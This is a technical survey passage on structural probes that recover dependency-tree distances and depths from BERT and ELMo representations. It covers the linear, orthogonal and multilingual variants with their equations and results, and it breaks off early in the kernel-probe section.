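# Variants of the structural probe: orthogonal, kernel, hyperbolic and labeled

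## The linear structural probe and what it leaves out

A structural probe is a small trained function that reconstructs the grammatical tree of a sentence from the numbers a language model computes for each word. Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced the method in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. Their probe is linear, and the tree it returns has no arrows or labels on its branches. Some later researchers replaced the probe's flat geometry with another, and others tried to recover the information missing from the tree.

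A language model represents each word of a sentence as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Each of the model's layers recomputes every word's vector using the vectors of the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. BERT, which Google released in 2018, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per word in its smaller version, and 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per word in its larger one. It learned mainly by filling in blanked-out words in ordinary text, and was given no parse trees during training.

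To find out whether such vectors carry grammatical structure anyway, researchers train a probe, a second, much smaller model that predicts the structure from the vectors. They keep the language model frozen, so training changes only the probe. Hewitt points out in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, his introduction to the method, that a successful probe is evidence that the model encodes syntax in a form the probe can extract. It doesn't settle the question people usually have in mind, which is whether the model has learned syntax in some broader sense.

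The structure is a dependency tree. In their textbook chapter *Dependency Parsing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2021) describe dependency grammar as an account of syntax purely in terms of directed relations between pairs of words. Every word except one, the root, depends on another word, called its head, and a labeled arc joins the two. In "The dog chased a cat", the root is "chased". "Dog" depends on "chased" as its subject and "cat" as its object, while "The" depends on "dog" and "a" on "cat", both as determiners.

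Ignore the arrows and labels for a moment and count the arcs on the path between any two words. That number is their tree distance, and five words give ten pairs:

| | The | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **dog** | | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **chased** | | | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **a** | | | | 0 | 1 |
| **cat** | | | | | 0 |

In the tree, "chased" is one step from "cat" and two steps from "a", even though "a" comes right after "chased" and before "cat" in the sentence. These distances are directly relevant to grammatical behavior such as agreement. In "The dog that scared the cats runs", the verb "runs" agrees with "dog", which is one step away in the tree, and not with the adjacent word "cats", which is three steps away.

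The table of distances also determines the whole undirected tree. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof. Joining every pair of words at distance 1 recovers the tree, and the tree determines every distance. So if a model's vectors reproduce the table, they encode the tree. Hewitt and Manning built their probe on this equivalence.

### Fitting distances and depths

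Write hᵢ for the vector of word i at some layer. The distance probe consists of a single matrix B, which multiplies every word vector, and the predicted tree distance between two words is the squared length of the difference between their transformed vectors:

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

If the model's vectors have m numbers and B has k rows, the transformed vectors have k numbers. k is the probe's maximum rank, the largest number of dimensions it can use to lay out the tree. A model has to store a lot besides syntax in its vectors, so Hewitt and Manning expected the tree to occupy only part of the space, and B can discard the rest.

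Training adjusts B on sentences that linguists have already parsed. For each pair of words, the loss is the absolute difference between the true tree distance and the predicted one. If the probe puts "dog" and "cat" at 2.6 where the tree has 2, that pair adds 0.6. Hewitt and Manning sum these errors over all pairs in a sentence, divide by the square of the sentence's length so that long sentences do not dominate, and add up the sentences:

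minimize over B: Σ over sentences of (1/n²) Σ over pairs of | tree distance(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

where n is the number of words in the sentence. The same B has to serve every sentence. That makes the test demanding, since almost any set of points could match one tree after enough adjustment, whereas a fixed matrix that works on unseen sentences has to exploit something regular in the vectors.

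A second probe predicts a word's depth, the number of arcs between it and the root. In the example, "chased" has depth 0, "dog" and "cat" have depth 1, and the two determiners have depth 2. The depth probe has its own matrix B, and its prediction is the squared length of the transformed vector, ‖Bhᵢ‖². It is trained with the same absolute error. The word with the smallest predicted depth is the predicted root.

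The distance probe outputs a table of decimal numbers, which a decoder has to turn into a tree. Hewitt and Manning use the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the words with the lowest total distance. Prim's algorithm finds it by starting from any word and repeatedly adding the shortest edge between a connected word and an unconnected one. Suppose the probe puts "a" and "cat" at 0.9, "chased" and "a" at 1.1, and "chased" and "cat" at 1.3, and the other distances are about right. The decoder takes the first two edges and leaves out the third, because the three words are already connected. This attaches the determiner to the verb, so one of the tree's four edges is wrong.

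### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, and they left the reason as an open question. A few months later Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, supplied a geometric one. Put the root at the origin and give every arc of the tree its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, with a step of length 1. Each word then sits where the steps from the root lead:

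| Word | Steps from the root | Coordinates | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| chased | none | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| dog | first | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| The | first and second | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| cat | third | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| a | third and fourth | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 |

The difference between "The" and "a" is (1, 1, −1, −1), and its squared length is 4, which is their tree distance. "Dog" minus "cat" is (1, 0, −1, 0), with squared length 2. The squared length equals the tree distance for all ten pairs. This follows from Pythagoras' theorem, because a path of four arcs consists of four perpendicular unit steps, and the squares of perpendicular steps add up. The last column also matches the depths, since the root is at the origin.

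The construction works for any tree, and a tree of n words needs n − 1 dimensions. Coenen and colleagues show that plain Euclidean distance can represent only chains exactly. The example's tree is a chain (The, dog, chased, cat, a), so it fits on a straight line at unit intervals. But in "The dog chased a cat yesterday", the verb has three neighbors, each one step from it and two steps from one another. For plain distances to match, "chased" must lie exactly halfway between "dog" and "cat", and also halfway between "dog" and "yesterday". That puts "cat" and "yesterday" on the same point, although they are two steps apart in the tree. Coenen and colleagues also show that every exponent below 2 fails on some tree. For exponents above 2, an exact layout always exists, but they know of no simple description of it.

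They also note that the steps need not be exactly perpendicular. In a high-dimensional space, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so a tree whose branches point in random directions comes close to the ideal. A language model could therefore build an approximate version by offsetting each word from its head in a separate direction, without any global plan for the sentence.

If the probe reproduced parse-tree distances exactly, every arc would have a squared length of 1. When Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's trained matrix to layer 16 of BERT-large, the average squared length ranged from about 1.2 for some grammatical relations to about 2.5 for others. The type of relation evidently has some effect on the geometry, but a probe trained only on distances treats that effect as error.

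### Scores and the 2019 results

Three attachment scores recur in this literature. UUAS, the undirected unlabeled attachment score, is the share of the true tree's edges that the predicted tree contains. The faulty decoding above gets three of four edges, a UUAS of 75 percent. UAS, the unlabeled attachment score, accounts for direction by measuring the share of words to which a parser assigns the right head. LAS, the labeled attachment score, also requires the right label on the arc. A parser that attaches "a" to "chased" but gets the other heads right has a UAS of four in five, counting the root. If it also mislabels "cat" as the subject, its LAS is three in five. Of the three scores, only UUAS applies to the original distance probe, which outputs neither heads nor labels.

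The distance Spearman correlation (DSpr) measures how well the predicted distances from a word to all the others preserve the true ranking, without using the decoder. Hewitt and Manning average it within each sentence length and then across lengths from 5 to 50 words.

They tested BERT and ELMo, an earlier model built from recurrent networks, on the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed newspaper text. They added four baselines to show what scores are possible without learned syntax. The first joins each word to the next. The second uses ELMo's layer 0, which encodes the spelling of each word but not its context or position. The third, "Decay", mixes the layer-0 vectors across the sentence, with weights that halve for each additional word of distance. The fourth, "Proj", passes the layer-0 vectors through a recurrent layer of ELMo's size with random, untrained weights.

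| Vectors | UUAS (%) | DSpr | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word joined to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Decay | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Proj | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

The first baseline's score of 48.9 means that nearly half of all arcs in this text connect adjacent words, so a probe that detected only adjacency would already get a respectable score. The comparison with Proj seems to us the most informative. Proj has the same capacity to mix context as ELMo's first layer but is untrained, so the 17-point gap between them is a fair estimate of what language-model training contributed. The corresponding gap for BERT-large is almost 23 points. Hewitt and Manning found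 that the trees from Proj deviate from the word-by-word chain mostly in simple ways.

They also varied the rank of B. In all three models, accuracy stopped improving at about 64 to 128 dimensions, out of 768 or 1,024, and they did not explain why the models agreed. Many later studies adopted 64 as the default. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses it, with the same squared distance and absolute error. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) repeated the method at that rank and obtained a best UUAS of 81.5 for BERT-base on the treebank's development sentences. GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, reached 78.3, and ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT, reached 76.2. The original finding has held up, although the newer and larger models did not score higher.

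### Where the probe is linear and where it is not

Computing a UUAS from a language model's vectors takes four steps, and researchers can make each step linear or nonlinear independently of the others. Much confusion about "linear" and "nonlinear" probes comes from treating the four steps as one.

The linear probe is named for the linear map, B, that it applies to the vectors. Multiplying by B can rotate, stretch and flatten the space but not bend it. Hewitt and Manning wanted a good score to be evidence about the vectors rather than about the probe's ability to learn, and they conceded that a deep network would parse better.

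The distance function in the original probe is already nonlinear, since doubling every vector quadruples every predicted distance. It is still simple because it corresponds to an inner product on the model's own space, given by the matrix A = BᵀB, so each predicted distance is a weighted sum of products of coordinates, with the entries of A as weights. Hewitt and Manning claim that the squared distances from a single such inner product match the tree for every sentence. A variant could keep the linear map and measure distance in a curved space, or keep Euclidean distance and make the map nonlinear.

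The training loss determines which B is selected but does not change what the probe can express. To isolate its effect, Hall Maudslay and colleagues kept the matrix and the distance formula but replaced the absolute error with the structured perceptron loss, a standard loss in parsing. This loss is the total predicted length of the true tree minus that of the current minimum spanning tree, and it reaches zero when the two trees coincide. On multilingual BERT, the change raised UUAS in seven of nine languages, including by 11.1 points in English, but lowered DSpr in all nine.

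This is because the perceptron only has to place true neighbors close together and other pairs far apart for the spanning tree algorithm to recover the tree, whereas the absolute error also trains the probe to match long distances. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues recomputed all distances from each method's decoded tree, the average difference in DSpr fell to 0.0006. One of their reviewers objected that a loss with a built-in tree constraint can't show whether the probe would find trees without it. They replied that the original probe trains on the same trees, rewritten as tables of distances. We think this reply is correct but limited. These results complicate comparisons between probes, because changing only the loss can move UUAS more than many changes to the geometry would.

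Finally, the decoder is a discrete, nonlinear algorithm. It returns a well-formed tree from any table of distances, even a random one, so a tree-shaped output is not evidence that the representations encode syntax. A uniformly random tree over n words contains each true edge with probability 2/n, which is 40 percent for the five-word example and 10 percent for a twenty-word sentence. UUAS is therefore a weak test on very short sentences. The decoder can also hide errors because it ignores every distance outside the edges it compares. DSpr is useful mainly because it exposes these errors.

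### Direction, labels and geometry

"A cat chased the dog" has the same four undirected edges as the running example, which join each determiner to its noun and both nouns to the verb. A perfect distance probe would therefore return the same tree for both sentences, and the tree wouldn't show who chased whom. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) states formally that a complete dependency tree is directed and labeled, and that the structural probe predicts neither the directions nor the labels.

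Direction is missing because distance is symmetric. The distance between "dog" and "chased" is the same either way, and the ten distances don't identify the verb as the root. Any of the five words could be the root, so the same undirected tree is compatible with five different sets of arrows. The depth probe provides the information needed to choose between them, but Hewitt and Manning trained and scored it separately. They also saw some merit in leaving direction out. Linguists disagree about whether a preposition or its noun heads a phrase, and about how to treat auxiliary verbs, and a model that encoded a different convention could still match most of the distances.

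The probe leaves out labels more completely, and cannot tell one relation from another. Its training target contains only counts of arcs, so a subject and an object each add 1. Vigneaux and colleagues report the probe's accuracy for each relation, but they calculate it by sorting the true edges by label afterwards.

The original experiments also don't show whether squared Euclidean distance is the best choice. At BERT-large's best layer, the probe misses 17.5 percent of the edges. Some of these may be absent from the vectors, and others may arise because the model's implicit grammar differs from the annotators'. Some could also be encoded in a form that no matrix B can map to perpendicular directions, and a probe with only one geometry cannot separate these cases. Coenen and colleagues proved that squared distance can represent any tree exactly, but a trained model might not represent trees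 this way. Hewitt and Manning asked which function of the distance would encode trees best, and answering that requires fitting other functions to the same vectors.

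## The orthogonal probe: a rotation shared between tasks, with a scale for each

The orthogonal probe is the variant closest to the original linear probe. It computes the same squared distance, but it splits the matrix B into a rotation of the model's vector space and a list of scales, one for each rotated axis. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, proposed the split so that several tasks could share one rotation while each kept its own scales. Comparing the scales shows which axes encode the dependency tree and which encode something else, such as word meanings.

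### Splitting the matrix

Singular value decomposition, a standard result of linear algebra, writes any matrix as a product of three simpler ones:

B = U D Vᵀ

U and V are orthogonal matrices. Their columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so multiplying by either matrix rotates or reflects the space without changing any length or angle. D is diagonal and only stretches or shrinks the space along its axes. Multiplying a word vector by B therefore rotates it, rescales its coordinates and rotates it again.

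The second rotation makes no difference to the probe. Write x for the difference hᵢ − hⱼ between two word vectors, and substitute the three matrices into the squared distance:

‖Bx‖² = (U D Vᵀx)ᵀ(U D Vᵀx) = xᵀV Dᵀ(UᵀU) D Vᵀx = ‖D Vᵀx‖²

UᵀU is the identity matrix, because U is orthogonal, and so U drops out. The probe only ever measures lengths, and a final rotation cannot change a length. D has nothing off its diagonal, so a vector d, the scaling vector, can replace it. With vₖ for the k-th column of V, the predicted tree distance becomes a sum with one term per axis:

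predicted distance(i, j) = Σ over k of dₖ² (vₖ · (hᵢ − hⱼ))²

The depth probe changes in the same way, with hᵢ in place of the difference.

Suppose that, after the rotation, the vectors of "dog" and "cat" in "The dog chased a cat" differ by (2, 1, 5) along the first three axes and agree on all the others. Scales of (0.5, 1, 0) turn this difference into (1, 1, 0), whose squared length is 2, the tree distance between the two words. The words differ most along the third axis, but that difference doesn't count because the axis has a scale of zero. The experimenter sets the linear probe's maximum rank in advance. In the orthogonal probe, V keeps all the dimensions of the model, and the rank is the number of scales that are above zero at the end of training.

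### Two penalties and several tasks

Ordinary gradient descent would not keep V orthogonal. V could then do some of the stretching itself, and the size of dₖ would no longer measure how much an axis matters. Limisiewicz and Mareček therefore add a penalty that grows as V departs from orthogonality:

λ_O (‖VᵀV − I‖² + ‖VVᵀ − I‖²)

I is the identity matrix and the double bars denote the Frobenius norm, so each term is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the product and those of the identity. This is a soft constraint, meaning that it penalizes departures from orthogonality without ruling them out. With a weight λ_O of 0.05, the penalty fell close to zero early in training, and weights ten times smaller or larger led to the same results.

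A second, optional penalty, λ_S Σ |dₖ|, is proportional to the L1 norm of d. It pushes the scales of weak axes to zero or close to it, making d sparse. Limisiewicz and Mareček left it off by default. In the experiments that used it, they turned it on only after the orthogonality penalty had dropped below 1.5, so that it wouldn't interfere while V was still becoming orthogonal. The full loss is the original probe's absolute-error loss plus the two penalties.

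The orthogonal probe can be trained on several tasks jointly, with one rotation V shared by all tasks and separate scales d for each. Each batch has 12 sentences from a single task, and batches from all tasks come in random order. Every batch updates V and the d of its own task.

The joint setup makes the axes comparable across tasks. Decomposing two separately trained linear probes would give two different rotations, so axis 40 of one would not correspond to axis 40 of the other. Training a single linear probe on both tasks would give only one set of scales, so we couldn't tell which axes each task needed.

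For a single task, the orthogonal probe can express exactly what a full-rank linear probe can. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), a comparison of probes on recent models, includes both. Sharing the rotation between tasks does restrict the probe, because all tasks must use the same set of perpendicular axes. The directions that matter to any two tasks must therefore either coincide or be at right angles. If BERT stored some aspect of word meaning along a direction at 45 degrees to a syntactic one, no shared rotation could have an axis along each, and the probe would have to approximate at least one of them. The accuracy lost in joint training therefore roughly measures how badly the restriction fits the vectors.

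### Four structures in BERT-large

Limisiewicz and Mareček trained their probes on each of the 24 layers of BERT-large, using the English Web Treebank, a collection of parsed web text. They defined a depth task and a distance task for each of four structures.

The first structure is the dependency tree. The second comes from WordNet, a database that links word senses to more general ones through a relation called hypernymy. "Dog" falls under "canine" and "cat" under "feline", and both of those fall under "carnivore", so "dog" and "cat" are four steps apart. With the rotated difference of (2, 1, 5) from the earlier example, scales of (0, 0, 0.4) would give this distance, since the scaled difference is (0, 0, 2) and its squared length is 4. The hypernymy distance task covers only pairs of nouns and pairs of verbs. The third structure is word order. A word's depth is its position in the sentence,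 and the distance between two words is the gap between their positions.

The fourth is a randomly generated tree for each sentence, which serves as a control task because its answers are arbitrary. Nothing in BERT's vectors can correspond to a random tree, so a probe that matches one must be memorizing its training examples. The correlations for random trees therefore come from the training sentences, while the others come from held-out sentences. Selectivity is the score on the linguistic tasks minus the score on the control task.

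The table gives rank correlations at the best layer for each task, averaged over sentence lengths as Hewitt and Manning did for DSpr. In the "Scales only" column, the probe rescales the original coordinates without rotating them.

| Task | Scales only | Linear probe | Orthogonal, one task | Orthogonal, all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency depth | .459 | .856 | .858 | .852 |
| Dependency distance | .513 | .843 | .842 | .832 |
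| Hypernymy depth | .572 | .892 | .882 | .873 |
| Hypernymy distance | .560 | .816 | .803 | .792 |
| Word position | .232 | .989 | .983 | .982 |
| Distance in word order | .441 | .980 | .979 | .976 |
| Random depth | .008 | .206 | .136 | .107 |
| Random distance | .149 | .242 | .220 | .208 |
| Average of the six linguistic tasks | .463 | .896 | .891 | .883 |
| Selectivity | .385 | .673 | .713 | .726 |

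The linear and orthogonal probes perform almost equally well on dependency distance (.843 and .842), as expected from the algebra. The poor results without a rotation show that BERT encodes syntax in directions that combine several coordinates, rather than in individual coordinates. A method that inspects one coordinate at a time would therefore miss most of the tree.

Selectivity rises from .673 for the linear probe to .726 for the orthogonal probe trained on all eight tasks. About three quarters of that gain appears when the orthogonal probe learns one task at a time, and joint training adds the rest. The whole gain comes from lower scores on random trees, since the linguistic average falls slightly, from .896 to .883. Limisiewicz and Mareček conclude that the orthogonal constraint makes a probe less prone to memorization. With one task, the two forms are mathematically equivalent, so the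 single-task gain must come from how the probe trains, not from a smaller range of possible probes. Even without the sparsity penalty, most of the scales shrank to nearly zero, which left fewer axes for fitting arbitrary trees.

The random-distance scores probably overstate memorization in every column. Limisiewicz and Mareček suspect that the probes learn general rules about distances in trees. For example, if one word is a single step from each of two others, those two are two steps apart. The results for the probe without a rotation support this explanation, since it scores only .008 on random depths but .149 on random distances.

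Joint training lowers accuracy more when a decoder turns the distances into trees. The orthogonal probe had a UUAS of 82.5 percent when trained on dependency distance alone, compared with 82.3 for the linear probe, but 79.0 when trained on all eight tasks. A jointly trained probe predicts both distances and depths, which together are enough to give each dependency a direction. An algorithm that Kulmizev and colleagues published in 2020 combines the two into a directed tree, making a shallower word such as "chased" the head of a deeper neighbor such as "dog". These trees had a UAS of 77.5 percent when the probe was trained only on dependency distance and depth, and 75.7 when it was trained on all eight tasks.

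### How many dimensions a tree needs

After training, the scales fall into two clearly distinct groups. Most lie between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻³⁰, and the rest are many orders of magnitude larger, so the choice of cutoff hardly matters. Limisiewicz and Mareček set every scale below 10⁻⁴ to zero and found the correlations practically unchanged. Then they trained again with the sparsity penalty at increasing weights:

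| Task | Axes without penalty | Weight 0.005 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency depth | 137 (.858) | 26 (.856) | 2 (.832) | 1 (.822) |
| Dependency distance | 189 (.842) | 76 (.835) | 21 (.784) | 14 (.746) |
| Hypernymy depth | 19 (.884) | 19 (.875) | 11 (.852) | 10 (.836) |
| Hypernymy distance | 263 (.805) | 92 (.792) | 60 (.756) | 52 (.737) |
| Random distance | 399 (.222) | 116 (.208) | 20 (.163) | 13 (.155) |

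(Correlations in brackets.)

For dependency distance, 76 axes do almost as well as 189. This fits Hewitt and Manning's finding that accuracy levels off at a rank of about 64 to 128, though here the number was learned in training rather than fixed in advance. Random distances used the most axes of any task, as expected if memorizing arbitrary trees requires capacity.

The most surprising result in the table is for dependency depth, where a single direction out of 1,024 gives a correlation of .822. With one axis, the predicted depth is the square of one scaled coordinate, so a perfect probe would put "chased" at 0, "dog" and "cat" at 1 or −1, and the two determiners at about 1.41 or −1.41. Distance can't be compressed this far, because separate branches of a tree need separate directions.

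That single direction may not encode much about the structure of the particular sentence. Main verbs tend to be near the root and determiners far from it, so an axis that sorted words by part of speech would rank their depths fairly well. Hewitt and Manning's depth probe found the root in over half of their sentences even when it used ELMo's context-free layer. The .822 shows that depth is easy to extract from BERT, but some of that information is probably available from the identity of the word.

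Limisiewicz and Mareček also removed random portions of the axes in use. Dropping half of them lowered the correlation for dependency distance from .842 to .741 and for hypernymy distance from .805 to .722, while the correlation for word position fell much further, from .983 to .526. They call information like word position focal, because a few axes encode most of it, and describe hypernymy distance as spread out.

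### Syntax and word meaning on separate axes

The main result is that at layer 16, where the joint probe's dependency scores peak, no dependency task shares an axis with a hypernymy task, whether the tasks measure distance or depth. Of the 1,024 axes, dependency distance uses 126 and hypernymy distance uses 131.

Had training selected the axes for the two distance tasks independently and at random, they would share about 126 × 131 / 1,024, or 16. The probability of sharing none would be below one in ten million. Independent choice is an artificial standard, though, because training adjusts the rotation to suit all the tasks. The other pairs of tasks at the same layer make a better comparison:

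| Pair of distance tasks, layer 16 | Axes used by each | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency and hypernymy | 126 and 131 | 0 | 16 |
| Dependency and word order | 126 and 70 | 23 | 9 |
| Hypernymy and word order | 131 and 70 | 7 | 9 |
| Dependency and random tree | 126 and 262 | 30 | 32 |
| Hypernymy and random tree | 131 and 262 | 19 | 34 |

Dependency and hypernymy are the only pair that separates cleanly, so joint training does not automatically separate all tasks. Syntax overlaps with word order well beyond chance. Limisiewicz and Mareček's explanation is that dependency arcs can often be predicted from word positions, and in Hewitt and Manning's data nearly half of all arcs connect adjacent words. Depth and distance for the same structure also overlap, and 48 of the 62 axes for dependency depth are also used for dependency distance.

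The perpendicularity is partly built into the method, since a joint probe can only return axes that coincide or are perpendicular. The experiment shows that the two structures can be probed under this constraint without sharing axes and with little loss. Joint training lowers the score for dependency distance from .842 to .832 and for hypernymy distance from .803 to .792.

The dependency and hypernymy distance tasks may have separated partly because the hypernymy task never compares a noun with a verb. A dependency probe can use directions that distinguish parts of speech, but a hypernymy distance probe has no use for them. However, the hypernymy depth task covers nouns and verbs together, and it shares no axes with the dependency tasks either.

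The orthogonal probe separates whole kinds of structure from one another. It uses a single scaling vector for every arc in the dependency tree, and its training targets are only counts of arcs, so it doesn't show which of the 126 axes each relation uses. Training it on both distance and depth gives the direction of each arc, but the probe still can't distinguish a subject from an object.

### How far the separation holds

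The split between syntax and word meaning depends on the layer:

| Layer | Axes for dependency distance | Axes for hypernymy distance | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 551 | 43 | 59 |
| 6 | 81 | 346 | 2 | 27 |
| 16 | 126 | 131 | 0 | 16 |
| 24 | 463 | 173 | 82 | 78 |

In the first layer, the two tasks share only somewhat fewer axes than expected by chance. By layer 6, where the joint probe's hypernymy distance scores peak, they share almost none. In the last layer, the overlap is at chance level, so the separation is a property of BERT's middle layers. The number of axes for dependency distance also more than triples between layers 16 and 24, which suggests that the tree is encoded less compactly near the output.

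Optimization is a second source of doubt. The linear probe's loss is convex in the matrix A = BᵀB, so any local minimum is also global. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that the orthogonal version loses this guarantee, so training could stop at a local minimum that isn't global. The correlations were still stable over six runs, with a standard deviation of .001 or .002 for the dependency tasks, though it reached .019 for random depths in the eight-task setting. However, the number of selected axes and their overlaps might vary more between runs than the correlations do, and Limisiewicz and Mareček give no spread for those counts.

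They claim only that BERT encodes the shapes of these two trees separately, not that syntactic and lexical information are uncorrelated in it, and they allow that differently annotated data might reveal an overlap. Their syntax trees follow Universal Dependencies, which makes content words the heads of function words. A scheme with the opposite convention would change the tree distances, and perhaps the axes too.

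*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) later used another method and weakly supports the same conclusion. It extracts a syntactic and a semantic component from the vector of a whole sentence. After trivial alignments are removed, the average cosine similarity between the two components is 0.1, with a spread of 0.1, where 0 would mean exactly perpendicular. The support is weak because two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular anyway in spaces with this many dimensions.

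None of these measurements shows that a model uses the separate axes when it predicts words. Testing that requires an intervention, which Limisiewicz (2024) carried out for gender in *Interpreting and Controlling Linguistic Features in Multilingual Language Models*. He trained one rotation of BERT-large's representations for two tasks, one on the factual gender that a pronoun conveys and the other on the stereotype attached to an occupation such as nurse. In the top four layers, he then zeroed the axes used for the stereotype, except those that mattered more for factual gender.

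Accuracy in predicting gendered pronouns rose only slightly, from 79.9 to 80.1 percent, and the gap between male and female pronouns shrank from 3.5 points to 1.3. Accuracy on masked words in general dropped from 51.6 to 48.9 percent. Removing all the stereotype axes, including those spared before, reduced pronoun accuracy to 74.7 percent. Axes found by an orthogonal probe can therefore affect a model's output. The thesis applies the filter only to gender, and a similar test for the dependency axes would reveal more about syntax than the overlap counts do.

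### One set of scales for many languages

The split also works the other way round, with the scales in common and the rotations separate. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021), in *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes*, used this to ask whether a multilingual model encodes the trees of different languages alike. Their model was multilingual BERT, and they sampled 4,000 sentences in each of nine languages. They compared three setups, each with a stronger assumption than the one before:

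- Every language has its own rotation and its own scales. This assumes nothing about what languages have in common.
- Every language has its own rotation, but all use the same scales. The space that encodes the tree must then have the same shape in each language, though it may point in different directions.
- All languages share both the rotation and the scales, so that the same directions must encode the tree everywhere.

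The results for dependency distance are rank correlations on data from the language concerned, followed by the change under the two stronger assumptions:

| Language | Own rotation, own scales | Own rotation, shared scales | Everything shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | .812 | .000 | .000 |
| Spanish | .858 | −.001 | −.007 |
| French | .856 | −.002 | −.006 |
| Slovene | .857 | +.001 | −.006 |
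| Finnish | .788 | +.001 | .000 |
| Indonesian | .841 | −.003 | −.013 |
| Arabic | .838 | −.001 | −.027 |
| Basque | .769 | +.001 | −.032 |
| Chinese | .830 | .000 | −.039 |

Using common scales barely lowers the probe's score in any of the nine languages. Limisiewicz and Mareček take this to suggest that the representations are isomorphic, meaning that a rotation can map one language's space onto another's. This test is weaker than it sounds, because each language still has its own rotation. The languages only have to match in how many directions the tree uses and how strongly those directions are stretched. Two languages could meet that requirement even if the direction that separates a verb from its subject in one corresponded to something quite different in the other. The thesis reports slightly different figures, with a loss of .017 for Indonesian, mainly because the separate Indonesian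 probe scores higher there.

Sharing everything is the more demanding test, but most of the languages lose little accuracy under it. The largest losses are in Chinese, Basque and Arabic. The loss tends to be smaller the more a language's grammar resembles that of English, and this resemblance has a correlation of .65 with the change in score. The amount of text in the language's Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training data, has a correlation of .44. Limisiewicz and Mareček infer that resemblance matters more. But with nine languages, even the .65 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the two factors have a correlation of .60 with each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Finnish loses nothing, even though it isn't related to English.

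Hypernymy transfers less reliably. With everything in common, the correlation for hypernymy depth falls by .305 in Arabic and .124 in Indonesian.

If one probe fits several languages, it should be able to parse a language that it has never seen. Limisiewicz and Mareček tested this by training on eight languages and parsing the ninth, again using predicted depths to direct the arcs. They compared their UAS with published results for biaffine parsers, which score every possible pair of head and dependent with a much larger trained network, on top of the same model:

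| Target language | Best earlier parser, no examples | Everything shared, no examples | Own rotation, no examples | Everything shared, 1,000 examples | Own rotation, 1,000 examples | Fine-tuned parser, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 51.4 | 52.9 | 34.4 | 57.2 | 60.6 | 80.1 |
| Basque | 50.3 | 58.8 | 39.1 | 63.5 | 66.0 | 74.8 |
| Slovene | 69.2 | 70.8 | 35.4 | 72.4 | 72.8 | – |
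| Finnish | 69.2 | 64.6 | 37.3 | 66.1 | 63.8 | 78.0 |
| Arabic | 44.5 | 57.5 | 41.0 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 83.9 |

Without any parsed sentences in the target language, the fully shared probe beat the earlier parsers in every case except Finnish, with a lead of 13 points in Arabic. Its training on eight languages may account for part of the lead. The setup with separate rotations fails here because it has no data from which to learn the new language's rotation. Limisiewicz and Mareček estimate that learning a rotation takes between 100 and 1,000 parsed sentences. At 1,000, separate rotations are ahead in Chinese, Basque and Slovene but still behind in Finnish and Arabic.

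The probe loses its advantage once the larger parser is trained on examples from the target language. In Arabic, ten examples raised the parser's score from 44.5 to 71.0 percent, above the shared probe's 68.6. Training the parser also changes multilingual BERT itself, while the probe uses the model's vectors unchanged. At 1,000 examples, the parser's lead over the better of the two probes ranges from 9 points in Basque to almost 20 in Chinese.

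## The kernel probe: a nonlinear function of the same distance

The kernel probe keeps the matrix B of the original probe but measures distance differently after applying it. In *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) saw no reason to expect that BERT stores syntax in a form that a linear transformation can recover, so they computed distances with kernels, functions that score how similar two vectors are. One kernel raised UUAS in all six languages they tested, and they concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. The improvement doesn't support that conclusion, because with the same matrix B, this kernel and the linear probe produce the same tree for every sentence.

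### How a kernel defines a distance

The obvious nonlinear alternative to B is a neural network, but White and colleagues considered that comparison unfair because a network has far more trainable parameters than a matrix. Kernels add no trainable parameters, which makes them one answer to the question of which families of nonlinear probes are principled. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) treats this as the central question about nonlinear probes.

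Write x for Bhᵢ and y for Bhⱼ, the transformed vectors of two words. The squared distance between them expands into three inner products:

‖x − y‖² = x·x − 2 x·y + y·y

Now suppose that a function φ, called a feature map, moves every vector into another space before the probe measures any distances. The same expansion holds there, with φ(x)·φ(y) in place of x·y. A kernel κ(x, y) is a formula that gives this new inner product directly from x and y, so the distance in the new space is

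‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² = κ(x, x) − 2κ(x, y) + κ(y, y)

and the probe never has to compute φ.

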